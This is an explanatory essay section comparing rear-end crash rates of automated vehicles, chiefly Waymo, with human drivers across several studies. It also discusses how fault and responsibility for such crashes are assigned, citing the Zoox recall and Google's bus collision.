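*Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, by Noah Goodall, used the crash and mileage reports that companies testing automated cars had to file in California. Other vehicles struck these cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles in automated mode, compared with 3.6 times for human drivers. The human figure comes from a project that recorded 3,500 volunteers driving 33.6 million miles, so it includes minor bumps that nobody would have reported to the police. The difference narrowed when Goodall compared only urban driving. Goodall also found no sign that the automated cars' rate had changed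 since reporting began in 2015.

Teoh and colleagues studied Waymo's cars between 2021 and 2024, counting only trips with no human driver and excluding motorways. They read the companies' descriptions of each crash and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared the rate of these crashes with the rate of police-reported crashes in the same cities. The table covers crashes between two vehicles.

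| Rear-end crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Struck the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |

Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, but this is based on only 13 crashes in about 50 million miles. The interval for the ratio of the two rates just includes 1, so the true rates could be equal. The evidence that Waymo's cars rarely run into other vehicles is much stronger, because they did so only twice, compared with about 22 times expected at the human rate.

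The two comparisons measure different things. Goodall counted even the lightest contact, whereas Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the automated-car crashes in their sample too minor for a police report. The cars and years also differ. Neither comparison can show whether automated cars have become better at avoiding these crashes or have many light bumps and few serious ones.

Goodall also notes that in 73% of automated cars' crashes, another vehicle struck them from behind. This percentage alone doesn't show that they brake badly, because even a car that never caused a crash could have a figure of 100%. Of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes that involved Waymo's driverless cars, the other vehicle was behind in 13, or 87%. That percentage is high because the cars rarely hit anyone in front of them.

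Another approach is to match crashes that happened in similar conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* found that automated cars were less likely to have an accident than human drivers in most similar situations. The exceptions were dawn or dusk, when automated cars were 5.25 times as likely to have an accident, and turning, when they were 1.98 times as likely. But the study compares accidents with other accidents, so these figures are better evidence of when each kind of car crashes than of how often it crashes per mile.

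None of these rates shows why the crashes happened. A count of rear-end crashes includes those where the driver braked late behind a robot waiting at a red light, those where the driver could not avoid a robot that stopped for no reason, and those where the driver was following too closely when the robot stopped for a child. Waymo's car was already stationary in 28 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept, but that doesn't show whether it had a good reason to stop. They judged that Waymo's car was or might have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64. They based these judgements on descriptions written by the company, and almost all the descriptions in the database have parts blacked out.

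The categories can also obscure relevant cases. To match the police data, Teoh and colleagues counted any crash with a motorcyclist as a motorcycle crash, whatever the direction of impact. So if a Waymo car had braked like the two Zoox vehicles, with the same result, the crash would not appear in the table above.

To find the cause, an investigator would need to know how hard the robot braked, what it was reacting to, how large the gap was and when the driver behind responded. NHTSA obtained some of this information by asking Zoox for hard-braking records. Someone still has to decide how much braking the driver behind should have expected.

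### Who is responsible

The manuscript puts the human at fault when an assumption about them fails. In the 2021 paper, Inala and colleagues explain that "fault" only means that the guarantee doesn't cover people who don't fit the model, and that they are not blaming the driver. They make the controller's designer responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable drivers satisfy.

The driver who brakes one second late is at fault under the manuscript's standard for failing to brake immediately, but under the 2021 standard the designer has to explain why the shield relies on people reacting within a tenth of a second. The later view is more convincing because the designer chose a gap of 8.3 metres and could have chosen 18.3, whereas the driver may not have known that there was a choice.

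The manuscript's standard applies to both sides, so it can also count against the robot. If people can expect a robot to brake gently, a robot that brakes hard for no reason is at fault when someone hits it. That seems right for the Zoox crashes, but a motorcyclist who accelerates towards the vehicle in front may share the blame. A theorem can be used to check whether the assumptions held, but not to divide responsibility between two parties who both made a mistake.

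Google accepted some of the responsibility for its car's collision with the bus, reasoning that the collision wouldn't have happened if the car hadn't moved. This is a weak test, since the same is true of the bus. A better reason is that the car pulled out in front of the bus when doing so was safe only if the bus yielded.

Recalls deal with the separate question of whether a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. Zoox argued for months that its vehicles' hard braking was not a defect, because the crashes were minor and the situations unlikely to recur. It eventually filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position". The regulator only had to show that the vehicles had contributed to the danger, not that the riders were blameless.

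Designers remain responsible for their assumptions after choosing them, since software changes can make those assumptions false or fail to make them true. Waymo believed it had corrected its cars' behaviour around school buses in November 2025, but later reports from the road showed that the cars were still passing them.
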